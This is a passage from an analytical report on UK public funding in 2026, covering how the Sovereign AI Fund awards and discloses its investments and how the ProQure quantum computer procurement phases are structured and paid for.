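
| Line | Announced before? | Already in a published budget? | Raises spending above the previous plan? | Raises total science spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, £500m | Yes, in June 2025 | Yes, within the £2bn for AI | No | No |
| Quantum research, skills and facilities, £1,013m | Yes: computing in June 2025, the rest in December | Yes, in UKRI's budget | No | No; it is a share of UKRI's fixed total |
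| – Research hubs (£13.8m) and skills centre (£12m) | Apparently not as separate awards | Probably, within UKRI's total | No | No |
| Purchase of quantum computers, up to £1,000m | No | No | Yes, as an intention for the 2030s | Unknown until a later Spending Review |

The computer purchase may not mean extra money for science. A future Chancellor could increase the research budget to cover the computers, or could tell the responsible department to buy them from a budget that hasn't grown, which would leave less money for other research.

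### The case for announcing it together

One of the government's two main arguments for presenting old and new money as one package is certainty. Quantum companies and research groups need years to develop a machine, and they plan better if they know public support will last. Kyle said in UKRI's *Ten-year backing for NQCC gives certainty to quantum computing* that long-term funding would give businesses "the confidence they need".

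The government also argues that the parts are worth more together. The science department described the March plan as joining research, manufacturing, software, hardware and procurement "into a single programme", and Kendall (2026) told Parliament that co-ordinated funding would support the purchase. The argument has some merit, because a company can use a development grant to pay engineers and build a prototype in 2027, then show investors that the government is a possible customer for the finished machine in the 2030s. Being able to point to both puts it in a better position to raise private money than in December 2025, when only the research funding was public.

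This is a good argument for announcing the purchase and explaining how it fits with the existing quantum computing budget, but it doesn't justify the £2.5bn headline. The Sovereign AI Fund has no part in the quantum programme, and the money for quantum sensing and navigation doesn't lead to the purchase of a computer. The certainty argument is also weaker the second time. Companies already knew about the computing money in June 2025 and the rest in December, so hearing the figures again in March told them little about whether the money would arrive. Further announcements don't make the budget any firmer. UKRI still describes its budget as "a guide", and DSIT reserved the right, perhaps sensibly, to move funding between years and cut back programmes that disappoint.

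Presenting old money as new can also mislead people outside the quantum sector. A particle physicist facing cuts in March 2026 could reasonably have asked why the government had just found £2bn for quantum computers and sensors. UKRI had settled half of it three months earlier, and the other half was for machines the government might buy in the next decade, so neither could have been diverted to physics that week. The Treasury explained most of this to Reuters in one sentence, which it could have included in its press release.

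## How the £500m Sovereign AI Fund is given out

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in young AI companies and offers grants, development contracts and free use of public supercomputers. Between its launch in April 2026 and early December, it announced at least eight investments but did not disclose how much it paid for any of them. The government doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of the £500m. Figures for the individual schemes suggest that more than half is for grants and contracts, which would leave a little over £200m for shares and running costs.

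### Who runs the fund and approves its deals

The fund doesn't seem to be a legal body of its own. It began as a unit inside the science department, which DSIT dates to November 2025 in its annual report, and its head, the Managing Partner, is a civil servant. When the fund buys shares, it does so through British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a company the government already owned. Narayan explained this to an MP in May, in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). A second answer from the same day, also in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), adds more detail. Together they give this division of work:

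- Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk.
- An Investment Committee, which the Managing Partner chairs, approves most deals, up to a set limit.
- BTI's board receives a monthly report from the committee and may decide exceptional cases itself.
- A Sovereign AI Strategy Board oversees the whole programme.

Narayan called the committee "independent", presumably meaning independent of ministers, since a civil servant chairs it. Narayan didn't say how large a deal has to be before BTI's board must approve it.

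The Managing Partner must stay out of decisions that involve their own financial or personal interests. Narayan's answer did not mention the fund's chair, James Wise, who is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. Balderton also invests in technology start-ups, so Wise could face similar conflicts of interest, although neither answer describes the chair as having a vote on individual deals.

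BTI belonged to the science department and has presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the fund. In July 2026, a week before the reorganisation, DSIT (2026) gave BTI as an example of a small public body that receives "minimal funding". BTI will no longer fit that description if it is to hold shares worth a large part of £500m.

No yearly budget for the fund seems to be public. Spread evenly over the Spending Review period, £500m is £125m a year, but investment funds usually start slowly because staff first have to find companies to invest in. The fund, which calls itself Sovereign AI, advertised the Managing Partner's job with a "multi-million pound operating budget" but gave no figure.

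### How the £500m divides

The best clue is in the launch announcement of 16 April, UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, which mentions a "£282 million offer" to support start-ups with research and development. If that money is part of the £500m, the rest is:

500 − 282 = £218m

The £282m is probably part of the £500m, though the announcement did not state this. Only about £260m of the Spending Review's £2bn for AI seems to be left after the fund and the other large commitments, which is too little for a separate £282m scheme.

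Two schemes account for most of the £282m. The fund plans grants of up to £160m over four years for datasets and automated laboratories, and in August the government opened a £100m scheme to buy research and development from AI companies. Together they total £260m, which leaves £22m with no published purpose. The total may be close to £282m partly by coincidence, because the second scheme seems to have been smaller in April, when Boardwave (2026), a network of software company leaders, described it as an £80m round.

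Free computing time probably costs the fund little. It comes from the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The science department paid for the resource separately, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The government expected to give start-ups computing time "worth tens of millions of pounds" in the first year. Adding that value to the cash would overstate what the £500m buys.

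### What a company can apply for

| Support | Usual size | Main condition | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £1m to £10m | A promising AI company in the UK | Shares |
| Computing time | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Substantive AI research in the UK | Sometimes a first option to invest |
| Grants | £1m to £9m in the first round | UK-registered lead applicant, project in the UK | A dataset or laboratory that others can use |
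| Development contracts | Up to £5m, as described in April | Technology past the early research stage | A tested product it may later buy |
| Visas | First ten free, decided within one working day | The company has received investment | Nothing directly |

When it buys shares, the fund works much like a private investor. Its staff look for companies in priority areas and invest beside private funds on market terms. Wise described the team to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) as venture investors who back national priorities "on commercial terms". Tech.eu put the usual investment at £5m to £10m, mostly in a company's first two funding rounds (seed and Series A). It also reported that the fund leads some rounds and joins others. Boardwave reported a cap of £20m. The fund's own strategy, Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), gives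 a maximum of £10m, but the government has described £1m to £10m only as "typical", so larger stakes are possible.

The process is most open for grants. According to the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, an applicant first sends a short expression of interest, which officials aim to assess within three working days. Those who pass submit a full application. Assessors score it out of five on feasibility, impact, governance and value for money, and it needs at least four on each. The Investment Committee then scores how well the project fits the fund's strategy and makes the final decision.

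A grant can cover all the eligible costs if the applicant won't profit from the result and gives everyone fair access. A commercial applicant normally gets half its eligible costs, or up to 70% in special cases, and has to raise the rest privately. The first round, which closed on 5 June, had only £9m, enough for nine of the smallest awards or one of the largest. The £160m programme still needed approval when the round closed. Under the science department's rules, any grant above £40m also had to go to the department's investment committee.

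Companies can apply for computing time year-round. The fund judges them on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and how much they need the computers. Awards are measured in GPU hours, and one GPU hour is an hour's use of one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculations. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 GPUs, so the maximum award of a million GPU hours is equivalent to using the whole machine for roughly eight days. By June the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in total, or about 17 months of the whole machine, and it doubled the time available to start-ups, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

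The fund also obtained a right of first refusal with some of the computing awards, which lets it take up a future investment in the company before others do. This gets something back for public computing time at little expense, because the fund can decline if the company does badly and, if it does well, has a place in a funding round that might otherwise have been full. The government obtained the right from "a number of" the first six recipients, but did not name them or give the terms.

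### What counts as British

The eligibility tests differ by type of support, and none of the published tests requires British ownership. The lead applicant for a grant must be registered in the UK, but foreign organisations can be partners. Sovereign AI asks applicants for computing time to do substantive AI research and development in the UK. One of the first recipients, Odyssey, has British founders and a UK research team but also operates in California. Isomorphic Labs, which received an investment in May, has its headquarters in London but was set up by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

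The fund seems to give most weight to where a company's research and senior staff are based. That is sensible for keeping skilled people in the UK, but it protects less well against losing control of the technology, because a foreign buyer can take over a company and keep its London laboratory open. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* covers how the fund treats companies that have headquarters abroad or later move overseas.

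### Awards so far

Kendall launched the fund on 16 April 2026 at the offices of Wayve, a self-driving car company. Wayve wasn't among the companies that received support. The table lists the investments up to early December and the first computing awards.

| Date announced | Company | What it does | Support | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum | Software that makes different AI chips work together | Shares | Not disclosed |
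| 16 April | Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio, Odyssey | Various, mostly training AI models | Computing time | Up to 1m GPU hours each |
| 27 April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | Shares, beside the British Business Bank | Not disclosed |
| 12 May | Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Shares | Not disclosed |
| By August | CuspAI | Design of new materials | Shares | Not disclosed |
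| 3 August | OLIX | AI chips | Shares, in a round of at least £100m or $100m | Not disclosed |
| 5 November | Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry and drug design | Cash, presumably for shares, and computing time | Not disclosed |
| 11 November | Fractile | AI chips | Shares, beside the British Business Bank | Not disclosed; whole round over £500m |
| 23 November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for military AI | Shares, beside NSSIF | Not disclosed; whole round $70m |

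The dates come mainly from UK government announcements, including *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* for Isomorphic, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) for OLIX and *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) for Potential Sciences. CuspAI appears in Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*, a page of job openings at companies the fund has backed.

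The large sums in the last column are the combined contributions of all the investors, and the state's share may be small. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) does not disclose the size of the state's investment in Agon. If all eight investments were in the usual range of £1m to £10m, the fund had spent between £8m and £80m on shares in its first eight months, or at most 16% of the £500m.

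The government says in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that it withholds the figures because they are commercially sensitive and most venture capital funds don't disclose theirs either. That is a fair reason not to publish the price of a single deal, since doing so could weaken the fund's position in its next negotiation. But private funds do report to their investors. This fund invests taxpayers' money, and it could give them a total for each year without revealing what it paid for any one company.

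### Money committed before the launch

The government told Parliament that the Sovereign AI Unit had already invested £8m in OpenBind, a consortium that aims to speed up drug discovery, and had given computing time to research projects (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Unit*). The unit's main funding was due to start the following April, so the £8m probably came from an earlier budget and shouldn't be deducted from the £500m, though the government's answer doesn't confirm this.

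Work on the awards announced at the launch had also begun earlier. The six computing recipients had won their awards in an open competition, and the fund must have negotiated with Callosum beforehand. Innovate UK also ran a grant competition called *Sovereign AI* in 2025, but there's no evidence that it used the fund's money.

### Fractile: one award in detail

Fractile, a start-up in London and Bristol, designs chips meant to run AI models faster and with less energy. On 11 November the government announced that the fund had joined a funding round worth over £500m, which valued the company at over £5bn (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The other investors included the British Business Bank and CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund.

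The valuation gives a rough idea of what the state could have bought. With the usual maximum of £10m, its share would be:

10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2%

Even £20m, the cap Boardwave reported, would buy only 0.4%. £10m would buy 2.9% of Agon, which is worth about £345m at November's exchange rate.

Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, citing the *Telegraph*, reported a far larger investment of "hundreds of millions of pounds". This is hard to believe, because £200m would be 20 times the usual maximum and would use up almost all the money that seems to be available for shares. The most likely explanation is that someone confused the fund's stake with the whole funding round, but only the fund can confirm this.

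If the stake was £10m and Fractile doubled in value without issuing new shares, the state's holding would be worth £20m. In practice, a growing company issues shares in later rounds, which reduces the percentage that earlier investors own. A 0.2% stake also gives the state almost no say in how the company is run unless the fund negotiated special rights, and it has not announced any.

Less than four weeks later, on 6 December, the government became Fractile's customer as well when it announced contracts worth £146.8m to buy AI hardware from Fractile and two other British companies, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). Fractile's chips will go into the AI Research Resource. If the £146.8m is split evenly, Fractile's order would be worth about £49m, several times the fund's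 usual maximum investment.

The order may matter more to Fractile than the investment. A company with £500m from private investors needs another £10m less than it needs a first large customer to test its chips and show others that they work. Holding shares in a supplier creates a risk, because an official who has backed a company has a reason to want it to win public contracts. Lumai's contract is mildly reassuring because the government mentioned fund investments only in the other two companies, so a fund investment doesn't seem to have been a condition for selling to the state.

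### The October top-up and the other AI schemes

Healey increased the fund in the autumn. On 24 October, a few days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £60m to help the fund invest directly in companies. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported on 28 October that the Budget had confirmed the £60m. But the Cabinet Office put the Budget's addition at £140m when it announced the Agon investment in November.

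An extra £60m would bring the fund to £560m, and an extra £140m would bring it to £640m. In early December Sovereign AI gave the fund's size as "£600M+", which fits only the £640m total. The £140m may include £80m for something other than direct investment, such as development contracts, but that is a guess. The extra money is not part of the £2.5bn, because it came seven months after the March package.

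In June the government listed five priority areas: efficient computing, new types of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and methods for checking that AI can be trusted. Along with the money, the Budget added physical and industrial AI, which includes robots and self-driving machines.

Ministers announced several other AI schemes in 2026, some under the fund's name and some not.

| Scheme | Amount | From the £500m? |
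|---|---|---|
| Grants for datasets and laboratories | Up to £160m | Probably |
| Competition for public services, August | £100m | Probably |
| Computing time for start-ups | Tens of millions in value | Probably not |
| AI Hardware Plan, June | Not a single sum | Apparently separate |
| Chip purchases, December | £146.8m | Apparently separate |
| Budget addition, October | £60m or £140m | No, on top of it |

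The August competition is part of the fund. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) calls it the "Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme", which suggests the £100m isn't extra money. The competition's first four contests ask companies for AI to automate work in the health service, make AI computing more efficient, connect military data systems, and test whether AI agents are secure. Companies keep the intellectual property and can get some payments upfront, which helps small firms that can't wait months to be paid.

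The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which the science department published on 8 June, covers chips, advanced materials and skills. The government's June update to the sector plan mentions it and the fund as separate measures. The December chip purchases also look separate, because the business department described them as building on the fund's investments. It is therefore reasonable to add them to the £500m as further support for AI, but adding the £100m competition would probably count the same money twice.

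### Is £500m enough?

The fund is small compared with private investment. British AI start-ups raised £6bn of venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to UKTN's *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI unit* (2026). The fund averages £125m a year, including grants and contracts, which is about 2% of the 2025 figure. Fractile's funding round in November was bigger than the fund's original four-year budget. The day before it hosted the fund's launch, Wayve announced £44m of new funding, more than four times what the fund would usually put into one company.

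*Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, criticised the fund's design. It called £500m in stakes of up to £10m "not transformative on its own" and argued that Britain's problem had not been a shortage of money for new companies. The European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, by comparison, has €5bn and is meant to invest at least €100m at a time. In June, a member of the House of Lords argued in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that Britain loses its AI companies to foreign investors when they need to grow, and that help at the start doesn't prevent this. Policy Connect's *The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Unit* welcomed the fund but also called for new legislation.

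The fund replies that it aims to pick fields in which Britain is already strong, not to outspend larger economies. It also aims to offer things a private investor can't, such as supercomputers, quick visas and a route to government contracts. Early money can also persuade private investors to follow.

This reply works best for very young companies. If a start-up is worth £40m, a £10m investment makes a real difference to it and buys the state a fifth of the enlarged company. The argument works less well for Fractile, where £10m would be under 2% of the round and private investors were clearly willing to pay. With about £218m for shares, the fund could make 21 investments of £10m or two of £100m. Many small stakes are the better choice for a fund of this size, since most start-ups fail and two large bets could easily both go wrong. But these should then mostly go to small companies. The autumn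 investments in Fractile and Agon suggest that the fund also wants to be seen investing alongside well-known private investors in large rounds, where its money makes the least difference.

### Chips or models

In the same Lords debate, several members asked why the fund wasn't building a national AI model, as France, Germany, South Korea and others are doing. One worried about relying on American companies. The minister answered that the fund wasn't meant to make the UK self-sufficient and would focus on areas where it could realistically develop an advantage.

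The awards so far are consistent with that. Of the eight investments, three are in chips or the software that runs them, three in science and medicine, one in defence and one (Ineffable) in a new type of general AI. Companies that train models have instead received most of the free computing time. This division makes sense because computing is usually a model builder's largest cost, while a chip designer mainly needs money for engineers and manufacturing.

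A national model would give the government more control over how the system behaves and where sensitive data goes. But even the full £500m would be little money for competing with the largest American companies, and the model could fall behind within a year. British companies design chips but depend on factories abroad to make the most advanced ones, so a British chip would still leave the country reliant on foreign suppliers. A good design can nevertheless bring in money and give Britain some bargaining power, and the state can support it by buying the product, as it did in December.

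### Profit or national capability

Wise describes the fund as both backing national priorities and investing on commercial terms. These aims are usually compatible, since a company that fails is no use to the country. They conflict when a foreign buyer makes a high offer for a company the fund has backed, because a commercial investor would sell for the profit, while an investor that cares about national capability might refuse.

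Narayan told MPs that the government would judge the fund by whether it helps important AI companies grow and stay in the UK, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry. He did not list a financial return, although Boardwave reported that the investments are expected to make one. The government has published no targets for national capability or financial return, so a future minister could call the fund a success if it did well on only one of them.

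The fund's results will depend on which companies it chose and the prices it paid for their shares, but it keeps those prices secret. According to a defence of the fund in EMEA Finance, some companies will fail but the growth of AI should make the investments worthwhile overall. Growth alone doesn't ensure this, because investors can lose money in a fast-growing industry if they pay too much for their shares.

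When the fund launched, the start-up news site 150sec complained that there was little information about how it would make decisions. The government has since published the scoring rules for grants and the criteria for computing time, and Narayan has explained who approves deals. For share purchases, the government has still published only priority areas and a general aim, although staff have the most discretion over these awards.

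In the Lords, one member asked for a promise that the Sovereign AI Fund wouldn't support companies that train AI on copyrighted work without a licence, wherever the training takes place. The minister replied that companies must obey UK law, including when they use publicly funded computing time. The reply doesn't cover a company that trains its model abroad, under another country's rules, and then receives investment in Britain.

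## How the quantum computer contracts are awarded

ProQure awards development contracts in two phases. In phase 1, Innovate UK pays firms up to £14m each to develop their quantum computers. Firms that do well can apply for a phase 2 contract of up to £75m. The government intends to spend up to £1bn on large machines in a separate purchase after 2030. On 5 December 2026 the business department announced that eleven firms would share more than £140m in phase 1, but their contracts were not yet final.

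Outsiders can follow this money more easily than the Sovereign AI Fund's share purchases. Innovate UK published the selection process, the payment terms and the timetable in March, before any company applied.

### From prototype to purchase

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government pays for | Development work and a testbed | A complete quantum computer for practical problems | Large quantum computers |
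| Maximum | £14m per contract | £75m per contract | £1bn in total |
| Timing | Planned for October 2026 to September 2028 | After phase 1 | Beyond 2030 |
| Who can apply | Organisations from any country, if most of the work is in the UK | Firms that pass the phase 1 assessments | No rules yet |

The contract limits in the UK government's competition notice include VAT, the 20% sales tax. A phase 1 contract at the limit therefore includes about £2.3m of tax, which leaves £11.7m for the work.

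Innovate UK pays all of a firm's eligible costs for 18 to 24 months but allows no profit. At least half of the contract's value must be spent on research and development, which includes building and testing prototypes but not producing machines in quantity.

Innovate UK pays firms quarterly in arrears, and only for milestones they have completed, which protects the taxpayer. But a firm with a full two-year contract has to spend about £1.5m of its own money each quarter before Innovate UK pays it back. That is easy for Quantum Motion, which raised $160m from investors this year, but much harder for a small university spin-out.

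Each firm must also open a testbed to outside experts before July 2028, three months before phase 1 is due to end. The testbed must be a complete, programmable machine with a live display of its performance, and it must come with training and documentation. Experienced users must be able to control it directly, in some cases down to the individual pulses that change the qubits. This access lets testers try problems the firm didn't choose, which makes it harder for the firm to show only the calculations that suit its machine.

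Innovate UK will judge the results on technical and commercial grounds and invite the firms that pass to apply for phase 2. They will then have to show that they can manufacture their next machine as well as design it. The notice does not specify how many phase 2 contracts there will be.

### Neither a grant nor a purchase

Through a ProQure contract, Innovate UK buys research. It sets the aims, pays the full cost and can hold the firm to agreed milestones. With a grant, a company usually proposes its own project and the funder often pays only part of the cost. Innovate UK doesn't buy the computer, as it would in an ordinary purchase, where the government pays the price of a finished product, including the seller's profit, and then owns it. The firm keeps its intellectual property and gives the government free licences to use what it develops during the project.

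The competition uses an exemption for research and development in the Procurement Act 2023, the main law on public purchasing. The rules that limit government subsidies don't apply, because the government is paying for a service. Buying finished machines would presumably fall outside the research exemption, which is one reason to run that purchase separately.

It also means that a phase 1 winner is not guaranteed a place in the purchase. A firm could build a successful testbed, win £75m in phase 2 and still lose the final order to a company that never took part in ProQure. Kendall made the route sound more direct in Parliament in March, but the competition notice is a better guide for a company planning its finances because it sets out the conditions under which the company applied.

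Innovate UK has used this method before on a much smaller scale. In its Quantum Catalyst Fund, firms could win up to £120,000 for a three-month feasibility study and then between £1m and £2.5m for a prototype (Innovate UK, *SBRI*). The whole fund was £15m, slightly more than one full ProQure contract.

### How Innovate UK chose the firms

Five independent assessors scored each written application on seven answers, which covered the proposed machine, its technical basis, how new it was, the project plan, the team, the cost and the commercial prospects. Firms that passed could then be invited to an interview, with a presentation of up to 40 minutes and up to 70 minutes of questions. They could also send a four-page reply to the assessors' criticisms.

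The interview panel's average score replaced the written score, which only determined who reached the interview. For example, a firm that scored 90% on paper and 75% at interview would rank below one that scored 78% and 80%. This is reasonable for quantum computing, because specialists can press a company on weaknesses it could hide in a good document, but it also puts a lot of weight on one meeting.

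A high interview score didn't guarantee a contract, because Innovate UK reserved the right to choose a portfolio with a mix of technologies, locations and levels of market readiness. If the three best applicants all built the same type of machine, for example, Innovate UK could fund two of them and give the third contract to a lower scorer with a different design, so that a single technical problem wouldn't stop all three projects.

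The technological part of this rule makes sense while nobody knows which design will win. The location part is harder to justify in a competition meant to find the best computers, though it may help to spread jobs. The December announcement emphasised the winners' locations, "from Edinburgh to Sheffield to London". Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether location changed any decisions.

The rules also exclude work that another public programme, British or foreign, already pays for. In October, Diraq, one of the winners, reached the final stage of an American programme for testing quantum computers, according to *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026). Its British project therefore has to be separate from its work for that programme.

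### The result of 5 December 2026

Innovate UK had planned to notify applicants on 11 August, award the contracts on 17 September and start the projects on 1 October. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the result eleven weeks after the planned award date. The interviews were due to begin on 20 July, the day Reeves left the government, so the reorganisation that followed may have caused some of the delay.

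The average award is about £12.7m:

£140m ÷ 11 = £12.7m

Innovate UK had expected to award up to ten contracts of at most £14m each, or £140m in total. The eleven firms will share almost exactly that amount, so Innovate UK seems to have kept to its original maximum total and added an eleventh firm by giving some firms less than £14m.

The table covers six of the eleven.

| Firm | Home country | What its qubits are made from | Phase 1 project |
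|---|---|---|---|
| Aegiq | UK | Particles of light | A prototype made of modular chips, designed for repeatable manufacture |
| ORCA Computing | UK | Particles of light | A system connected to the UK's supercomputer network |
| Quantum Motion | UK | Electrons in silicon | A silicon-based computer, with work on new materials and batteries |
| Diraq | Australia | Electrons in silicon | An open-access testbed for research on error correction |
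| Infleqtion | US | Uncharged atoms | A computer with 1,000 physical qubits |
| Quantinuum | US, with a large British operation | Charged atoms (trapped ions) | A testbed built with Nu Quantum and Riverlane |

*Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment* (Woollacott, 2026) is the source for the details of the Aegiq and Diraq projects, and *Britain Chooses Quantinuum for Experimental Trapped-Ion Quantum Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) is the source for Quantinuum's.

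Infleqtion (2026) reported an award of £14m, the maximum. The other ten firms therefore share about £126m, an average of £12.6m each. Infleqtion's new machine will have ten times as many qubits as the one it has delivered to the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC). The size of Quantinuum's award is undisclosed.

These six firms use four different kinds of qubit, each with its own weakness. Trapped ions, for instance, are very accurate but slow. Silicon firms can use manufacturing methods from ordinary chip factories, but have so far built machines with few qubits.

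Infleqtion and Quantinuum (2026) both announced that they had won a contract, but the department's wording implied that the contracts were still to come. EconoTimes reported on 6 December that the awards were subject to final contracts. Under the competition rules, a contract becomes binding only when both sides have signed it, and a firm can't claim for work it did before the agreed start date. An award in early December therefore didn't yet entitle a firm to any money.

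Projects must start on the first day of a month, and firms have up to 30 days to complete the paperwork, so 1 January 2027 looks like the earliest realistic start date for most projects. If Innovate UK keeps the original deadlines, a firm starting then will have 18 months to open its testbed instead of 21. A firm that starts after 1 April 2027 will not be able to finish the minimum 18-month project by the end of September 2028. Innovate UK could extend the deadlines, but that would delay phase 2.

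### Which budget pays for phases 1 and 2

The government doesn't appear to have said which budget pays for the development contracts. The most likely source is the "over £500 million" for quantum computing. Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for quantum at UKRI, told Woollacott that ProQure was part of UKRI's Quantum Technologies Priority Programme. In March the science department said the £500m was to help computing companies scale up, which is also ProQure's purpose. Innovate UK can move funding between ProQure's two phases, so both phases probably share a budget.

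If the £500m does pay for both, the maximum number of full phase 2 contracts is:

(£500m − £140m) ÷ £75m = 4.8

That allows four contracts, with £60m left for all other quantum computing work over four years. By the estimate above, computing may get as much as £559m, which would pay for five. But that money probably also has to support the NQCC and other research, so even four is optimistic. Unless Innovate UK makes the phase 2 contracts much smaller than £75m, more than half of the eleven firms will have to stop after phase 1.

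The yearly budgets may be a tighter limit. UKRI has set aside £171m for quantum companies in 2028-29 and £180m in 2029-30. If phase 2 began in October 2028, only 18 months of the Spending Review period would remain. Half of the first year's budget and all of the second year's come to about £266m, enough for only three full contracts even if ProQure took all of it. UKRI could add money from its research budget, or it could let the contracts run beyond March 2030, in which case the next Spending Review would have to pay for part of phase 2 as well as for the purchase.

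Phase 1 is easier to afford. If spending were spread evenly over the 21 months from January 2027, it would use about £80m of the £151m for quantum companies in 2027-28.

### What the £1bn is for

In *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, the Treasury described a procurement programme "worth up to £1 billion". A reader could easily take this as the total for ProQure. On that reading, phase 1 and four full phase 2 contracts would use £440m, leaving £560m for the large machines.

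Innovate UK, by contrast, wrote that the early phases would "help inform" a later purchase with its own budget of up to £1bn. On this reading, ProQure could cost up to £1.44bn in total, with all of the £1bn left for the machines.

Innovate UK's reading has better support. In *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, the science department listed the computing money as additional to the £1bn, and in December the business department again described the £1bn as the budget for a purchase beyond 2030. Reuters also reported it as money to spend on quantum computers. PostQuantum's *UK Commits £2 Billion to Quantum Technologies, Launches First-of-Its-Kind Procurement Programme* (2026) treated the £1bn as the budget for all the phases after phase 1, which would include phase 2, but no official text supports this.

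The government has not set a number of machines, a price or a technical standard. The £1bn could buy four computers at £250m each or two at £500m. NQCC's *The UK has thrown down the gauntlet on quantum* comes closest to a standard, giving the aim as machines "capable of delivering a billion quantum operations by 2031". The number of operations is how many steps a computer can complete before errors spoil the calculation. It is a better measure than the number of qubits, because a machine with thousands of unreliable qubits may be less useful than a smaller, more accurate one.

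However, the national milestones in the same article are a million operations by 2030 and a billion by 2033. Either the government expects ProQure to reach the billion-operation milestone two years early, or 2031 is when it hopes to place the order, not when the machine has to work. The answer could decide whether a company bids.

The NQCC also called the £1bn an "advanced market commitment". In such a commitment, a buyer usually promises to pay a set price for a product that meets a published standard. The company takes the risk of developing the product but knows what it will earn if it succeeds. ProQure doesn't yet offer such a promise. The government has announced a maximum budget and an intention to buy, and it can withdraw the development funding.

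### The case for an early promise to buy

A company that hopes to sell a large quantum computer in 2031 has to hire engineers and build production lines years earlier. Development contracts reduce the risk to its investors that the machine won't work, and a promise to buy reduces the risk that a working machine won't find a buyer. The Treasury argued in March that the purchase would help firms prove there was demand for their machines and raise more capital.

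The sum is large for the British industry. The NQCC estimated in March that the UK's quantum start-ups had so far raised a little over £1bn from private investors. A government order of similar size could change how investors see the market.

Ministers also want to keep quantum companies in the UK. Westminster Brief recorded a House of Lords exchange in February in which one member worried that British quantum firms were taking American money or moving abroad. The minister said that procurement would help to keep them in the country and give them a chance to export. This is plausible, because a company that has sold a working machine to its own government can point to it when selling to foreign customers.

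Most of the industry praise for the plan came from firms that stood to gain from it. The Treasury's release quoted the heads or founders of five companies. Quantum Motion has since won a phase 1 contract, and Riverlane and Nu Quantum are partners in Quantinuum's project. The other two, Oxford Quantum Circuits and Callosum, have both received public investment. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good value for taxpayers.

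PostQuantum, whose founder runs a quantum consultancy, made a stronger argument for the plan's design. The government tests machines before deciding what to buy, and it can stop after each phase. If all eleven projects failed, the loss would be about £140m, not £1.14bn.

There is some evidence that the government can turn an early promise to buy into an order. Its June update to the sector plan listed a £150m advance commitment to buy new AI chips, and the £146.8m of chip contracts announced in December probably came from that money. But AI chips are much closer to finished products than large quantum computers are.

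The promise is also worth less to any one firm than the £1bn headline figure suggests. If the eleven winners had equal chances and nobody else could bid, each firm's expected sales would be at most £91m. Competition from outside ProQure, or a smaller purchase, would reduce that. The promise will probably help the leading two or three firms raise money and do much less for the rest.

In the science department's release, Frances Saunders, who chairs a Royal Academy of Engineering group on quantum infrastructure, supported the focus on procurement but warned that it wouldn't be enough, because companies also need shared facilities and capital to expand manufacturing. A firm that can't get time in a specialist laboratory in 2027 would benefit little from an order in 2031.

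### Choosing a design too soon

Innovate UK will have to narrow the field in about autumn 2028, when the budget may allow only three or four full phase 2 contracts. That is more than a year before the first national milestone, a million operations by 2030. A design that develops slowly could lose its funding just before it would have overtaken the others.

The portfolio rule is a partial safeguard because it lets Innovate UK keep several technologies going at once. It works well with eleven firms but much less well with four. The open purchase is a better safeguard because a company that loses in 2028 could return with a better machine after 2030. However, it would have to survive on private money until then, and losing a government competition could make that money harder to raise.

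Independent testing should make the choice better informed. The NQCC expects to give technical advice as the government narrows down designs and suppliers, and it shares UKRI's £20m for testing with the Quantum Software Lab. But Quantum Motion, Aegiq and ORCA are already partners of the centre, and Infleqtion has supplied it with a computer. The staff's knowledge of these machines is useful, but they may find it awkward to fail a long-standing partner. Publishing the test methods and results would help, as would giving the National Physical Laboratory an equal say.

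The timetable is also a problem. If the testbeds open at the end of June 2028 and phase 1 ends in September, testers will have about three months to examine up to eleven very different machines. A firm that opens its testbed early will give testers more evidence.

### Machines that aren't ready

PostQuantum doubted that companies could turn laboratory results in error correction into dependable national machines within four or five years. Error correction can require anywhere from a handful to about a thousand physical qubits for each reliable one, depending on the method and the quality of the hardware. Infleqtion's 1,000-qubit machine could therefore provide anywhere from roughly one to a few hundred reliable qubits.

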